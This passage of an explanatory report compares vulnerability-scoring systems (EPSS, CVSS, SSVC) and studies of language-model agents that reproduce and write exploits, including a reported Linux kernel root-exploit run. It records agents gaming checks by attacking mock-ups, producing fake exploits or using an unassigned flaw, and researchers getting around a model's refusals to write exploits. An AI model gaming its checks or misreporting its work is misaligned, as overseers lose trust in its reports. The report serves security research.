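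The EPSS rule takes far less work, but it misses 1,417 vulnerabilities that attackers tried to exploit, compared with 686 for the CVSS rule. Lowering the EPSS cut-off until both rules have about the same coverage makes the comparison fairer. *Introducing EPSS Version 4* (Jacobs, 2025) does this for about 239,000 vulnerabilities. Fixing everything with a CVSS score of 7 or above gave 74.6% coverage at 50.7% effort and about 6% efficiency. EPSS gave roughly the same coverage at 6% effort and 47% efficiency.

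The CVSS rule selects about 121,000 vulnerabilities to catch some 7,000 that attackers will try to exploit, while EPSS catches the same number by selecting only about 14,000. A team therefore makes about 17 fixes for every useful one under the CVSS rule, compared with about two under EPSS. The average company could not follow the CVSS rule anyway, because the rule selects half of its vulnerabilities, which would take more than three months to fix.

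FIRST does not recommend a particular cut-off. A small team may prefer high efficiency, while a hospital may accept more wasted work for better coverage. The three percentages do not account for how much damage an attack would do, which CVSS partly measures.

The comparison also favours EPSS by including every published vulnerability, since attackers try to exploit many of the same ones month after month. In December 2022, sensors detected attempts against nearly 8,000 vulnerabilities, about two thirds of all those with a recorded attempt since 2016. Most of these must have been old targets, with years of publicity and exploit code for the model to use, which makes them easier to judge than newly published vulnerabilities.

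### *Ties at the Top*

Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, tested both scores on new vulnerabilities. They used archived data to reconstruct each score as it stood 30 days after a vulnerability's publication, so that later information couldn't affect it. They assumed a team could examine only 5% of the vulnerabilities, so they selected the top 5% by each score. A selection counted as a success if CISA added the vulnerability to its KEV catalog in the following 180 days. They excluded vulnerabilities already in the catalog.

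| | Published 17 March to 31 December 2025 | Published January to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | 38,368 | 15,141 |
| Selected by each score | 1,919 | 758 |
| Later added to KEV | 40 | 11 |
| Of those, caught by EPSS | 16 | 3 |
| Caught by CVSS | 5 | 4 |
| Missed by both | 21 | 6 |

A random 5% would have caught two of the 40 on average, so in 2025 EPSS caught eight times as many as chance would predict. Even so, a team using EPSS would have examined 120 vulnerabilities for each one that later entered the catalog, compared with 384 for a team using CVSS.

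The CVSS results depend heavily on how the team breaks ties. CVSS scores have one decimal place, so thousands of vulnerabilities share the same score. In the 2025 data, 241 vulnerabilities scored above 9.8 and took the first places on the list. That left 1,678 places for the 3,743 vulnerabilities that scored exactly 9.8. Martinuz and Ceravolo gave these places to the vulnerabilities published earliest, a rule they had set in advance.

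Three of the 40 vulnerabilities scored above 9.8 and six scored exactly 9.8. Depending on the tie-break, CVSS could have caught between three and nine, well below the 16 that EPSS caught. For early 2026 the range is one to five, so a different tie-break could have put CVSS behind EPSS. Choosing at random among the tied vulnerabilities there would have caught 2.6 on average. EPSS scores are much finer, and ties made no difference to its results.

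Doubling the budget to 10% helped more in the 2025 data than in the 2026 data. At 10%, EPSS caught 20 of the 40 in the 2025 data and CVSS caught nine. In the 2026 data, EPSS still caught three of the 11, while CVSS caught five instead of four.

The results also depend on who assigned the CVSS scores. Most came from vendors and other organisations, not from NVD staff. When the researchers used only the scores from NVD staff, CVSS caught only one of the 40 in 2025 and none in 2026. NIST's decision to stop rescoring most vulnerabilities makes a CVSS ranking depend even more on the vendors' own scores.

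A vulnerability's ranking can change within weeks. Seven days after its publication, CVE-2025-68613 had a CVSS score of 9.9 from an outside organisation and an EPSS score of 0.035, which put it in the top 5% by both measures. By day 30, NVD staff had scored it 8.8, which moved it out of the top 5% by CVSS, while its EPSS score had risen to 0.638. CISA added it to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog in March 2026.

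The 2025 result is reasonably strong evidence that EPSS version 4 identified new targets better than CVSS. The 2026 result is too small to reverse this, because EPSS and CVSS differed by only one vulnerability. If EPSS still caught 40% of such vulnerabilities on average, it would catch three or fewer out of 11 about 30% of the time. Nobody has yet run this test on version 5.

### Why the catalog and the sensors disagree

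EPSS looks much better when it is tested against sensor data than against the KEV catalog, because the two record very different things. Jacobs and colleagues calculated how a team would have done if it had fixed exactly the vulnerabilities in the catalog in December 2022. Its efficiency would have been 53%, the share of vulnerabilities in the catalog against which sensors detected exploitation attempts that month. Its coverage would have been 5.9%, the share of all vulnerabilities with detected attempts that were in the catalog.

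A vulnerability enters the catalog once and usually stays there, even if attackers lose interest. Cyentia Institute's *Why does EPSS score some CVEs on the KEV so low?* adds that the catalog's low-scoring vulnerabilities tend to require local access or an existing account, or to have no published exploit code. Sensors at the edge of a network are unlikely to detect attacks on these vulnerabilities. But they may be very useful to an attacker who has already broken in, so a low EPSS score is poor evidence that a vulnerability in the catalog is harmless.

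*Vulnerability Management Chaining* (2025), by Shimizu and Hashimoto, used a different measure of exploitation, vendors' reports. In the sensor data that Jacobs and colleagues used, 82% of exploited vulnerabilities had an EPSS score of 0.088 or more. *Predictive Exposure and Cryptographic Readiness* (2026) reports that the share was only 49% in a test on 28,377 vulnerabilities, apparently Shimizu and Hashimoto's test. Shimizu and Hashimoto propose that a team first keep the vulnerabilities that are in the KEV catalog or have a high EPSS score, then drop those with a low CVSS score.

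Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*, checked monthly EPSS scores for 1,226 vulnerabilities in CISA's catalog. Only 19.9% had reached 0.5 before CISA listed them, and another 22.4% had no score before then. The researchers conclude that EPSS "rarely predicted exploitability".

That conclusion depends on the choice of 0.5, which is a very high bar for a rare event. FIRST itself estimates that a cut-off of 0.5 finds only about 45% of the vulnerabilities that sensors detect attempts to exploit. Some vulnerabilities also enter the catalog on the day they become public, before EPSS can score them. Still, the finding rules out the common practice of waiting for a high EPSS score before doing anything.

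Nucleus Security's *EPSS Score Is Predictive, but Late* raises a similar problem. For 22 vulnerabilities that CISA listed between October 2025 and March 2026, the median change in EPSS score was 121 times larger after listing than before. Some rise after listing is expected because the model uses the listing as a feature. The scores' lack of movement before listing is more worrying, although Nucleus examined only 22 of the 122 vulnerabilities listed in that period.

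Martinuz and Ceravolo's data are more encouraging. They repeated their test with the top 5% chosen on day 7 instead of day 30. For 2025, EPSS's top 5% included 23 of the 60 vulnerabilities that CISA listed in the next 180 days. CVSS's included 14, and would have included at most 21 under any tie-break. EPSS's lead came entirely from vulnerabilities listed after day 30, as each top 5% included ten of the 22 listed between days 8 and 30. For early 2026, CISA listed only six between days 8 and 30. EPSS's top 5% included four of them and CVSS's included two.

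### What the sensors miss

A signature-based sensor can detect an attack only if somebody has written a signature for it. The sensors are also concentrated where company networks meet the internet, so they are much less likely to detect attacks on cars, medical devices or factory equipment. Jacobs and colleagues mention a flaw in the remote keys of certain cars, which would probably never appear in their data even if thieves used it every day. They also cannot distinguish attackers from researchers who scan the internet for vulnerable machines, though they believe researchers cause only a small part of the activity.

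Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues (2026), in *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge*, scored the vulnerabilities in a reconstruction of the Ukrainian power network that attackers shut down in 2015. They attribute the very low EPSS scores of substation equipment to a lack of interest from criminals, who would struggle to profit from such attacks. The shortage of sensors is another likely reason. Under either explanation, a low score does not show that the risk is low for a power company whose most likely attacker is a foreign government.

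### Private data and closed code

FIRST does not release the model, its code or the attack data, partly because its commercial partners object. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) criticised version 2 for this in 2022. Outsiders cannot retrain the model, find out why a particular vulnerability scores 0.03, or check how much one partner's sensors affect the result.

Outside researchers can still check the predictions because FIRST keeps a public archive of every daily score. Koscinski's team and Martinuz and Ceravolo both used the archive, but they lacked the sensor data, so they had to test EPSS against the KEV catalog, which the model was not built to predict.

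### No information about the user's systems

EPSS gives every organisation the same score for the same vulnerability. It doesn't account for whether the photo website filters out long captions, whether its printer is reachable from the internet, or what an attacker would gain. JupiterOne's *EPSS Exploration Of Exploits* calls "exploited in the wild" a "relatively meaningless label", because attacks vary so much in timing, target and volume. An attempt detected on one network is little help in predicting whether another will face one.

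Reachability analysis, or an agent like the one Goldberg and Engelberg tested, can supply some of the missing information. A team could use EPSS to rank its vulnerabilities and then check whether attackers could reach the ones at the top.

### Learning from a time when exploits took longer to write

EPSS learns from past attacks, but language models may be changing how attackers choose their targets. In the past, a vulnerability with no public exploit code was less likely to be attacked, partly because each attacker had to write an exploit from scratch. If a language model can write one quickly, the absence of public code is less reassuring, and EPSS will score such vulnerabilities too low until it has learned from enough new attacks.

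EPSS could also score a vulnerability too high. Language models make it easy to publish exploit code that does not work, and such code would still raise the score if the model counted it as a real exploit. *FORGE* (2026) objects that EPSS uses the existence of exploit code without checking whether it works. Attackers could also publish fake code to distract defenders, or choose low-scoring vulnerabilities because fewer people fix them. In 2023 Jacobs and colleagues knew of no evidence that attackers did either.

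Retraining is the obvious remedy. In a press release, Empirical Security (2026) says it trained version 5 partly "with the Mythos crisis in mind". It also improved the tool that recognises exploit code. But FIRST has described training on 12 months of data. If version 5 uses a similar period, most of its data predate April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

Version 3 of EPSS took its vendor and weakness features from the NVD, which no longer adds these details to many new records. Since version 4, EPSS has used the CVE record as a backup, but that works only if the organisation that wrote the record filled in the fields.

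### Decisions instead of scores: SSVC

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which CERT/CC helped develop as an alternative to CVSS, gives a recommended action instead of a number. CISA's version asks four questions:

1. Is anyone exploiting the vulnerability, or is there at least a public demonstration of how to do it?
2. Could an attacker automate the attack?
3. Would the attacker gain total or only partial control of the software?
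4. How badly would an attack affect the organisation's essential work and the public's well-being?

The answers lead through a decision tree to one of four labels. "Track" and "Track*" both mean fixing the vulnerability on the normal schedule, but "Track*" also means monitoring it more closely. "Attend" means fixing it sooner, and "Act" means fixing it as soon as possible.

Unlike EPSS, SSVC takes account of the user's own situation, but someone has to answer the fourth question, and that answer can affect the result more than attackers' activity does. Koscinski and colleagues applied SSVC to 13 Microsoft vulnerabilities in the KEV catalog. All 13 came out as "Act" when the impact was set to "high", but none did when it was set to "low", and five of them then came out as plain "Track".

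SSVC also ranks coarsely. In the power-network reconstruction, 621 of 659 entries were rated "Track", which gives a team little help in deciding which of them to handle first. SSVC's first question is also about whether exploitation is happening now, not whether it is likely in the next month. CERT/CC therefore suggests combining the two systems, so that a high EPSS percentile makes the recommended action more urgent.

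### Looking backwards: NIST's metric

EPSS predicts future attacks, but a defender may also want to know whether attackers have already used a vulnerability without anyone reporting it. NIST's *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* proposes a way to estimate this from old EPSS scores. If a vulnerability had scores p₁, p₂, … in successive 30-day periods, the probability that attackers tried it at least once is

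1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…

A vulnerability that scored 0.05 in each of 12 periods would have a 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%, probability of being exploited in at least one of them. A defender could use such results to look for vulnerabilities missing from the KEV catalog.

The formula assumes that attacks in one period are independent of attacks in earlier periods. Suppose 100 vulnerabilities score 0.05 every month, and attackers try the same five each time. The scores are perfectly calibrated each month, but after a year attackers have tried only five of the 100, rather than the 46 that the formula predicts. Since attackers do return to old targets, the formula may give figures that are much too high. Hellsten and colleagues used the same reasoning to extend EPSS to a full year, which raised the median score in part of their data from 0.03 to 0.35, so that figure may also be much too high.

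### How far the systems disagree

Koscinski and colleagues compared CVSS, EPSS, SSVC and a research model called the Exploitability Index on 600 vulnerabilities that Microsoft disclosed between April and July 2024. Only five vulnerabilities were in the top 100 of all four systems. After the researchers sorted the scores into bands, agreement between any two systems was no better than chance.

The bands exaggerate the disagreement. EPSS gives nearly everything a score below 0.1, while CVSS gives most vulnerabilities more than 5, so the two could rank every vulnerability in the same order and still almost never put one in the same band. Rank correlations avoid this problem, and those between CVSS and EPSS were weak to moderate. The researchers also took all their EPSS scores from the day Microsoft disclosed the last batch, when 142 of the 600 vulnerabilities had no score yet.

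Hellsten and colleagues found closer agreement between systems with similar aims. On 113 vulnerabilities, EPSS had a rank correlation of 0.77 with IronMiner, a private system from the defence company Lockheed Martin that estimates how likely a vulnerability is to be in the KEV catalog. SSVC correlated only weakly with either system. Some of the study's researchers work for Lockheed Martin.

Much of the disagreement therefore comes from the systems measuring different things. A flaw that would let someone black out a city can be very severe but very unlikely to be attacked in the next 30 days. Hellsten and colleagues suggest combining the scores into a weighted total, but they concede that the weights are subjective and that they have not tested whether the total improves decisions.

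## Datasets of vulnerabilities proved exploitable: CVE-GENIE

A CVE record documents a vulnerability, and EPSS estimates how likely attackers are to try to exploit it. Neither shows that the vulnerability can be exploited. To show that it can, researchers need a runnable copy of the vulnerable software and an exploit that works on it.

Few collections of such pairs exist because building them by hand is slow. *CVE-Genie* (Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2018 project in which 43 people spent over 3,600 hours reproducing 368 memory flaws in Linux, about ten hours per flaw. The paper's system, also called CVE-Genie, uses language models to do similar work for a few dollars per record.

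### What a CVE record leaves unproved

A CVE record's main purpose is to tell administrators what to update. It seldom includes the vulnerable code, instructions for setting it up or a working exploit, and it may describe the flaw wrongly. Lotfi, Katsis and Bertino (2025), in *Automated Vulnerability Validation and Verification*, came across several problems of this kind while trying to reproduce 102 records:

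- The record for a flaw in TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, said how large an input had to be to trigger the flaw. An input of that size did nothing, and the public demonstration used a much larger one.
- The summary of a flaw in curl's library didn't mention that the faulty code runs only in versions built with a particular Apple component.
- Debian's copy of sudo, a program that lets users act as administrators, had a version number in the vulnerable range, but Debian had already backported the fix.

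A rebuilt system with a working exploit would settle such questions. It would also let classifier developers check their labels by running the code, as Zhang and Chen's agent did.

### A crash, a demonstration and a usable attack

People use "exploit" for different levels of evidence. The weakest is a crash, like the one in the invented image library, which proves only that the fault is present.

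A proof of concept demonstrates that the flaw has the effect its record describes, such as letting an outsider run a command. The researchers control the machine, so they may know exactly how it is set up and may have switched off some of its protections.

A usable attack has to work on somebody else's machine, where input filters or isolation may stop it.

These levels are close together for some flaws. For example, a single request that makes a web server hang is already a complete attack. The levels can be far apart for memory flaws, where CVE-Genie's successes relied on crashes and so do not show that an attacker could take control of the program.

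### 428 of 841 records

Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits*, first presented CVE-Genie as a way to produce test data for fuzzers, patching tools and language models. It works in four stages:

1. It collects the CVE record, the affected source code and any public information about the flaw.
2. It installs the vulnerable version on an isolated virtual machine.
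3. It writes an exploit and runs it there.
4. It writes a separate program that runs the exploit and checks whether it had the expected effect.

The researchers ran the system on 841 records published between June 2024 and May 2025. It used two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, which are now well out of date. Their training data ended before June 2024, so they could not have memorised the answers. The researchers gave records that failed two more attempts. In total, CVE-Genie reproduced 428 vulnerabilities (51%) in 267 projects. Nearly half of those vulnerabilities had no earlier public exploit that the system could have copied.

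Ullah and colleagues say the 841 records are all those from that year with public source code. That seems too few, since the Linux kernel's developers alone were assigning CVEs to thousands of bug fixes. The researchers presumably applied some further filter, so the 51% may not hold for open-source flaws in general. But the mix of flaws looks typical. About 55% of the 841 belong to the 25 weakness types MITRE considers most dangerous, the same share as among all records from that year.

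### The cost per success

Ullah and colleagues report an average cost of $2.77 per record, which almost certainly includes failures, although they do not say so. In their trials, successful runs cost about $2 on average and failed runs up to $4. About half the records succeeded, so an average over all of them would be just under $3, while an average over successes alone would be near $2. If the figure does include failures, the 841 records cost about $2,330 in total, or $5.44 for each of the 428 successes.

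The true cost per success may be higher. CVE-Genie tried the failed records three times, and three failed runs at close to $4 each would have raised the average well above $2.77, so $2.77 may be the average for a single run. In that case, each success cost about $11 to $16, depending on how many records succeeded at the first attempt. These figures leave out the researchers' time, but even $16 is far less than the cost of ten hours of an expert's work.

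### Checking the exploits

CVE-Genie borrows its check from hacking contests in which players prove a break-in by retrieving a hidden code word. The checking program runs the exploit and prints the code word only if it detects the right effect. For a flaw that lets outsiders delete data, for example, it creates an entry in the database, runs the exploit and checks whether the entry is gone. A second model reviews the checking program to make sure nothing else could make it print the code word.

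Such strict checking was necessary because, in trials, models that could not install a program sometimes built a mock-up and attacked that instead. Some installed the latest version rather than the vulnerable one, and others produced fake exploits.

Ullah and colleagues then reviewed a random sample by hand. All 50 of the successes they checked were correct, though the error rate could still be up to about 6%, or about 25 of the 428. Of the 50 reported failures they checked, 12 were working exploits that the system had wrongly rejected. If that proportion holds for all 413 failures, the true number of successes is closer to 530.

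Checks on flaws that slow a program down are less reliable. In one case, an exploit counted as successful if the program took more than three seconds to respond, so the same exploit might pass on one computer and fail on a faster one.

### Why half the records failed

Of the 413 failures, 198 ran out of money or time. *FORGE* attributes a further 110 to problems with installing the software and 52 to errors in the virtual machine or the models. Seven flaws needed features of Windows or macOS, which CVE-Genie's Linux machine lacked. Success also varied with the type of flaw:

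| Type of vulnerability | Share reproduced |
|---|---|
| A text pattern that takes extremely long to match and makes the program hang | 79% |
| Input that a database runs as a command | 52% |
| Input that runs as code in another visitor's browser | 46% |
| Use of memory that the program has already released | 30% (3 of 10) |

Only 18% of the flaws in desktop applications succeeded. CVE-Genie works through text commands, so it cannot click buttons or look at a screen.

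None of these causes means a flaw is unexploitable. FORGE, which tests records in a simpler way, tried 287 flaws that CVE-Genie had failed to reproduce and triggered 182 of them. The dataset therefore provides examples of exploitable flaws but no reliable examples of unexploitable ones. A classifier trained to separate CVE-Genie's successes from its failures might mostly learn which software is easy to install.

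### Seventy-one of 102 records in containers

Lotfi and colleagues at Purdue University rebuilt the vulnerable software in containers and reproduced 71 of their 102 records (70%). A person had to intervene for seven of these and confirm the result for another four, so the system reproduced 60 (59%) by itself. Each record cost about $0.50 on average, and a successful exploit took about four and a half minutes.

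The 70% is not comparable with CVE-Genie's 51%. Lotfi and colleagues chose their records by hand, and 15 of the 71 successes are flaws in TensorFlow. About two thirds of the 71 already had a public exploit. Many of the records date from 2020 to 2022, so GPT-4o, the main model they used, may have seen some of those exploits in training. The model sometimes refused to write exploits, and the researchers got around its safeguards.

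Their system failed on Log4Shell, one of the best-documented flaws of recent years, because it could not set up the software correctly. Installing old software seems to be as hard for these systems as writing the exploit.

### CyberGym and recorded attacks on containers

CyberGym, a benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley, avoids the installation problem by starting from flaws that OSS-Fuzz has already found. OSS-Fuzz supplies a working build of each project and an input that triggers the fault, so every task has a known solution. However, CyberGym covers almost nothing except memory faults in C and C++, so it would not include a flaw like the one in the invented web shop.

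The benchmark covers 188 projects. NYU's *AI agents are getting better at writing code* reports that in early tests with it, models found 17 new bugs, 15 of them zero-days, but only about 2% of all the flaws. Newer models have since found many flaws in real projects, so that percentage is now mainly of historical interest.

*A Novel Container Attacks Data Set for Intrusion Detection* (Oğur, 2022), a master's thesis from Middle East Technical University, records attacks instead of collecting exploits. It addresses a shortage of training data for systems that monitor running containers for break-ins. Oğur selected container vulnerabilities from CVE records of 2019 to 2022, set up vulnerable images in Kubernetes, and monitored them during simulated attacks. The thesis also tests two standard classifiers on the resulting data.

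A detector can learn from such a dataset what an attack looks like while it is happening, which it cannot learn from source code or a CVE record. But simulated attacks are more uniform than real ones, so the detector might learn to recognise how the test attacks were scripted and miss an attacker who works more slowly or uses the same flaw differently.

### FORGE's results beside EPSS and CVSS

FORGE, from the software company Dynatrace, doesn't rebuild the original project. It writes a small application around the vulnerable package and attacks that. A language model then rates how far each attack got. FORGE tried 603 of CVE-Genie's 841 records, excluding memory flaws in C and C++:

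| Result | Records |
|---|---|
| FORGE could not build a working application | 179 |
| No evidence of exploitation | 15 |
| Triggered: the attack set off the flaw | 81 |
| Exploited: for example, the attacker obtained private data | 295 |
| Compromised: for example, the attacker took full control | 33 |

In total, 409 attacks (68%) at least triggered the flaw. The average cost was $1.50 per record, or about $2.20 for each of these attacks. An automated audit of 91 ratings found sufficient evidence for 92% of them.

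*FORGE* then compares these results with EPSS and CVSS scores and finds almost no relationship. The attacks succeeded against 68.6% of vulnerabilities with an EPSS score below 0.001 and 62.5% of those scoring 0.1 or more, but the higher group had only 32 vulnerabilities, too few for the difference to be meaningful. Success rates also varied little across CVSS scores.

Much of this flatness comes from the design of the test. FORGE makes its applications easy to exploit, and it succeeded against 409 of the 424 it built. The overall success rate therefore depends mostly on whether FORGE could build an application, which neither EPSS nor CVSS is designed to predict. Build failures varied greatly by programming language, with 74% of the Rust records failing but only 6% of the PHP records.

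The result also isn't evidence against EPSS, which forecasts what attackers will try. Knowing that two thirds of the vulnerabilities are exploitable under favourable conditions would not help a company choose which to fix first. Attackers use a much smaller share of new vulnerabilities, only about 1%. This is probably partly because real systems have defences that FORGE's applications lack, which make them harder to exploit. But many flaws may go unused because attackers already have enough others that work.

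### Benefits of releasing the exploits

A working exploit confirms that a flaw is present, so scanner developers can test whether their tool finds it. Maintainers can use the exploit to check that a patch stops the attack, and companies can run it on copies of their own systems to see whether their alarms go off. Security experts quoted by ReversingLabs value CVE-Genie mainly for this last use.

FORGE writes detection rules from its recorded attacks. Of its 392 rules for network traffic, 93% raised no alarm on 1,000 invented harmless requests. A rule that never raises an alarm would also pass this test, and FORGE has not yet tested whether the rules catch real attacks.

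### What each project released

The same collection saves attackers the work of writing exploits. Ullah and colleagues still published CVE-Genie's code, all 428 exploits, the checking programs and the full logs. They left out only vulnerabilities without a public patch, and they write that nothing they released will therefore "aid attacks against unpatched systems".

That holds only if "unpatched" means that no patch exists. Systems whose owners have not installed an available patch, like the invented printer, remain open to attack. In the extended version of the paper, Ullah and colleagues concede that attackers could also use CVE-Genie, but they expect defenders to gain more from it.

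Lotfi and colleagues also released their system and exploits so that others could repeat and build on the work. They say they studied only publicly known flaws and ran everything in isolated containers. These precautions make the experiments safe but do not affect what other people do with the exploits.

FORGE's release includes its code and the results for each record. *FORGE* acknowledges that its attacks are working exploits but argues that the risk is acceptable for three reasons: the attacks would need adapting to real systems, the knowledge FORGE stores concerns types of flaw rather than particular targets, and detection rules accompany the exploits. The detection rules protect only those who install them. The need for adaptation is the strongest reason, but it will matter less as language models get better at adapting attacks.

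Oğur's dataset is also public, but it is much less of a problem because measurements of a container under attack are far less useful to an attacker than the exploit.

### How much withholding would achieve

If an old model can produce an exploit for between $5 and $16, keeping CVE-Genie's 428 exploits secret would not stop a well-equipped attacker. *Can AI weaponize new CVEs in under 15 minutes?*, by valmarelox, reports a cost of about $1 per exploit for another system, whose developers also published their results. Secrecy would do more to hinder people who lack the skill or the access to models to run such a system.

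Releasing the systems probably matters more than releasing the 428 exploits. The exploits become less useful as people install updates, but CVE-Genie can also be run on newly published records. Attackers would still need a capable model that will write exploits, and the large developers now block most such requests from unverified users. The open models that Ullah and colleagues tried in 2025 performed poorly, but open models have improved a lot since then.

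Because EPSS uses public exploit code as an input, publishing an exploit may also raise a vulnerability's score before any attacker takes an interest in it. The higher score would be justified if publication made attacks more likely.

None of the three exploit-writing projects tried a compromise, such as publishing the rebuilt systems but giving the exploits only to vetted researchers. Anthropic restricts its strongest models for security work in a similar way. The drawback of restricting the exploits is that people without access could not have run the 428 exploits to check that they work.

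## What an exploit costs: OpenAI's Linux kernel study

CVE-Genie wrote exploits for perhaps $5 to $16 each, but only for already published flaws. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that a much harder job, finding unknown flaws in the Linux kernel and using them to take full control of a machine, cost an average of about $1,280 per flaw.

The kernel is the core of an operating system. It controls the hardware and keeps each user and program within its permissions. An ordinary Linux user can change little beyond their own files, while the administrator account, called root, can change everything. An exploit that gives an ordinary user root access is a local privilege escalation. "Local" means the attacker must already be able to run programs on the machine.

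### From 2,308 candidates to 948 flaws

OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes a system of agents that search for flaws, test them, write exploits and propose patches. Markovic (2026), in *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits*, reports that the researchers wanted to see how well the strongest models could do this in a very large and important codebase. The Linux kernel has more than 40 million lines of code and runs Android phones, cloud services and supercomputers. In February, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) noted in *Patch-to-PoC* that no one had systematically studied whether agents could reproduce even known kernel flaws.

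In mid-October, OpenAI ran its agents on the latest kernel without giving them a list of flaws to start from. The agents used the model that OpenAI released three weeks later as GPT-6 Cyber. One group picked out the security-relevant code that users with few permissions can reach, about 7% of the total. A second group read that code and listed 2,308 possible flaws within 12 hours. Other agents tried to trigger each one on an isolated virtual machine and succeeded with 1,724 (75%) within 30 hours.

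The next agents worked on the most promising of these flaws. Their test machines ran a common desktop version of Linux with its usual protections switched on. The agents demonstrated 291 information leaks and wrote 1,169 exploits that gave an ordinary user root access. Some exploits used the same flaw, so there were 948 distinct flaws. The system also wrote a patch for each one.

The headline of The Hacker News' *OpenAI AI Pipeline Generates 948 Linux Root Escalation Exploits in 30-Hour Run* (2026) gives 30 hours for the whole job, but that figure covers only the work up to reproducing the flaws. Radar Digital's *OpenAI generates 948 root exploits on Linux for US$ 1.2 million* (2026) reports that the run and its analysis took ten days.

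In an early run, agents claimed 200 root exploits, but human reviewers found that 20 of them used a different, unknown flaw instead of the assigned one. Either flaw gives an attacker root, so a maintainer who patched only the assigned flaw would leave the other one open. OpenAI tightened the instructions and added a separate check that each exploit uses the assigned flaw.

Nearly all the evidence comes from OpenAI's own tests, as Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) points out. The kernel's developers provide some outside confirmation. By the end of the ten days they had fixed 61 of the flaws, were preparing patches for another 43 and were publicly discussing 299. Some of this work was independent of OpenAI's reports.

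The 948 patches are best treated as proposals, because agents' patches for DARPA's planted flaws often passed every automatic test but failed human review. OpenAI's agents use a newer model and may do better. OpenAI also has people review each exploit, patch and severity rating before it reports a flaw to the maintainers.

### What the $1,280 covers

The run cost $1,213,430 in API credits, the units in which OpenAI charges for use of its models. The cost per item depends on what one counts:

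| Result | Number | Total cost divided by that number |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws | 2,308 | $526 |
| Reproduced flaws | 1,724 | $704 |
| Root exploits | 1,169 | $1,038 |
| Distinct flaws with a root exploit | 948 | $1,280 |

Each of these figures covers more than one stage. The $1,280 includes the search, the unsuccessful candidates, the information leaks and the patches. An attacker with this system would pay somewhat less for the same exploits, because they would not pay for patches.

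On the other hand, the bill leaves out model development, test machines, the salaries of the experts who designed the system, and human review. At curl, assessing one report takes 1.5 to 12 person-hours. If kernel flaws took as long and reviewers cost $70 an hour, review would add $105 to $840 per flaw. An attacker could skip most of the review too.

Human labour is only a rough basis for comparison, but the difference is large enough to hold anyway. In the 2018 Linux project, people took about ten hours to reproduce a known memory flaw by hand. At $70 an hour that is $700, almost exactly what OpenAI paid per reproduced flaw, but its agents also had to find the flaws. Writing a full exploit takes people much longer, with a median of 22 days once the flaw was known, according to RAND's 2017 study. Even at $32 an hour, a single 40-hour week would use up $1,280.

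Brokers' prices for exploits would be a worse comparison, because buyers pay partly for secrecy and exclusive use, and nobody could sell each of 948 ways of getting root on the same kernel for the price of the first.

Researchers made this kind of comparison well before models could attack a kernel. In April 2024 Richard Fang and colleagues at the University of Illinois reported that an agent using GPT-4 had exploited 13 of 15 known vulnerabilities when given their CVE descriptions, but only one without them. They estimated the cost at $8.80 per success, compared with $25 for half an hour of an expert's time. The sample was tiny, the half hour was an assumption, and the agent could search the web, where exploits for many of the flaws were already public. The result is now of historical interest because OpenAI's agents found the flaws themselves.

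### Whether attackers will pay less

A low average cost per exploit in OpenAI's laboratory makes attacks cheaper only if people outside OpenAI also need less money, skill and time to produce exploits, the exploits work reliably enough, and attackers can use a model good enough to write them.

The strongest evidence is on cost. In July 2026 OpenAI had run the same system with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which exploited 166 flaws for $513,690, or about $3,090 each. By October the cost per flaw had fallen by 59%, even though developers had been fixing the kernel in the meantime. OpenAI also spent more than twice as much in October. Later finds in a search are usually harder, so an October run as small as July's might have cost even less per flaw.

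An attacker also doesn't need 948 exploits. About 41% of the candidates led to a distinct root exploit, so an attacker who tried candidates at random would succeed on the second or third, on average. Anyone who has to build such a system first will pay far more than $1,280 for the first exploit, but later ones should cost roughly the average.

Finding flaws is also getting cheaper with models that anyone can use. Xint's *The falling cost of a hack* reports a test of seven such models on a critical flaw in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The flaw was not in the models' training data. The best model from eight months earlier ran for 25 hours and cost $350 without finding it. Another model found it for $43 in July, and in September one found it in 13 minutes for $4.24.

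Xint sells vulnerability scanning. The test covered a single flaw that the testers already knew was there, whereas a real attacker also pays for searches that find nothing. It measured only the cost of finding the flaw, and writing an exploit for a modern browser usually takes much more work.

### A reporter's first vulnerability

The people who built OpenAI's system are security specialists, so their results show little about what a beginner could do. Greg Otto, a CyberScoop reporter with no coding experience, tried to find out. *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before* (Otto, 2026) describes how he used two free language models to find, test and report a flaw in six hours.

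The flaw was in WPIDE, a WordPress plugin that lets administrators manage files and edit code and is used by more than 40,000 sites. The flaw is a cross-site request forgery: an attacker can trick a logged-in administrator's browser into sending the site a command. A third party confirmed the flaw within 24 hours, and it received a CVE identifier.

Otto needed help with nearly everything. He used Google's Gemini Flash 3.8 to help choose a target that was widely used and well maintained but complicated enough to hide a mistake. Its suggestions were WordPress add-ons, where over 90% of WordPress vulnerabilities occur, and then file tools in particular. He used a model to find out what to install, which program to open the code in and what to search for. He didn't know what the search term meant and treated such terms "like directions on a map". He also needed AI to explain the token that WordPress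 uses to check where a request came from, which is essential to understanding this type of flaw.

Otto already had a basic grasp of how the security industry works, and he sensibly avoided both abandoned software and heavily studied systems like Linux. He also wrote about an attempt that succeeded, and reporters who spend six hours finding nothing are less likely to publish an article about it.

Otto concludes that "for many classes of bugs, the barrier for discovery has disappeared". That seems about right for simple flaws in web software. The Hacker News reports that VulnCheck similarly thinks novices now need little or no technical expertise to detect vulnerabilities. But Otto's experiment involved finding and demonstrating a flaw, which is easier than breaking into somebody's website. To exploit this flaw, an attacker would also have to lure an administrator into opening a malicious page.

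It is also much easier than writing a kernel exploit. OpenAI's specialists had to decide how to divide the work, what counted as success and how to catch agents that had used the wrong flaw. But once such a system exists, people who couldn't have designed it can run it. If a comparable system became public, the skill needed to get a kernel exploit might fall towards Otto's level.

### Speed and failed attempts

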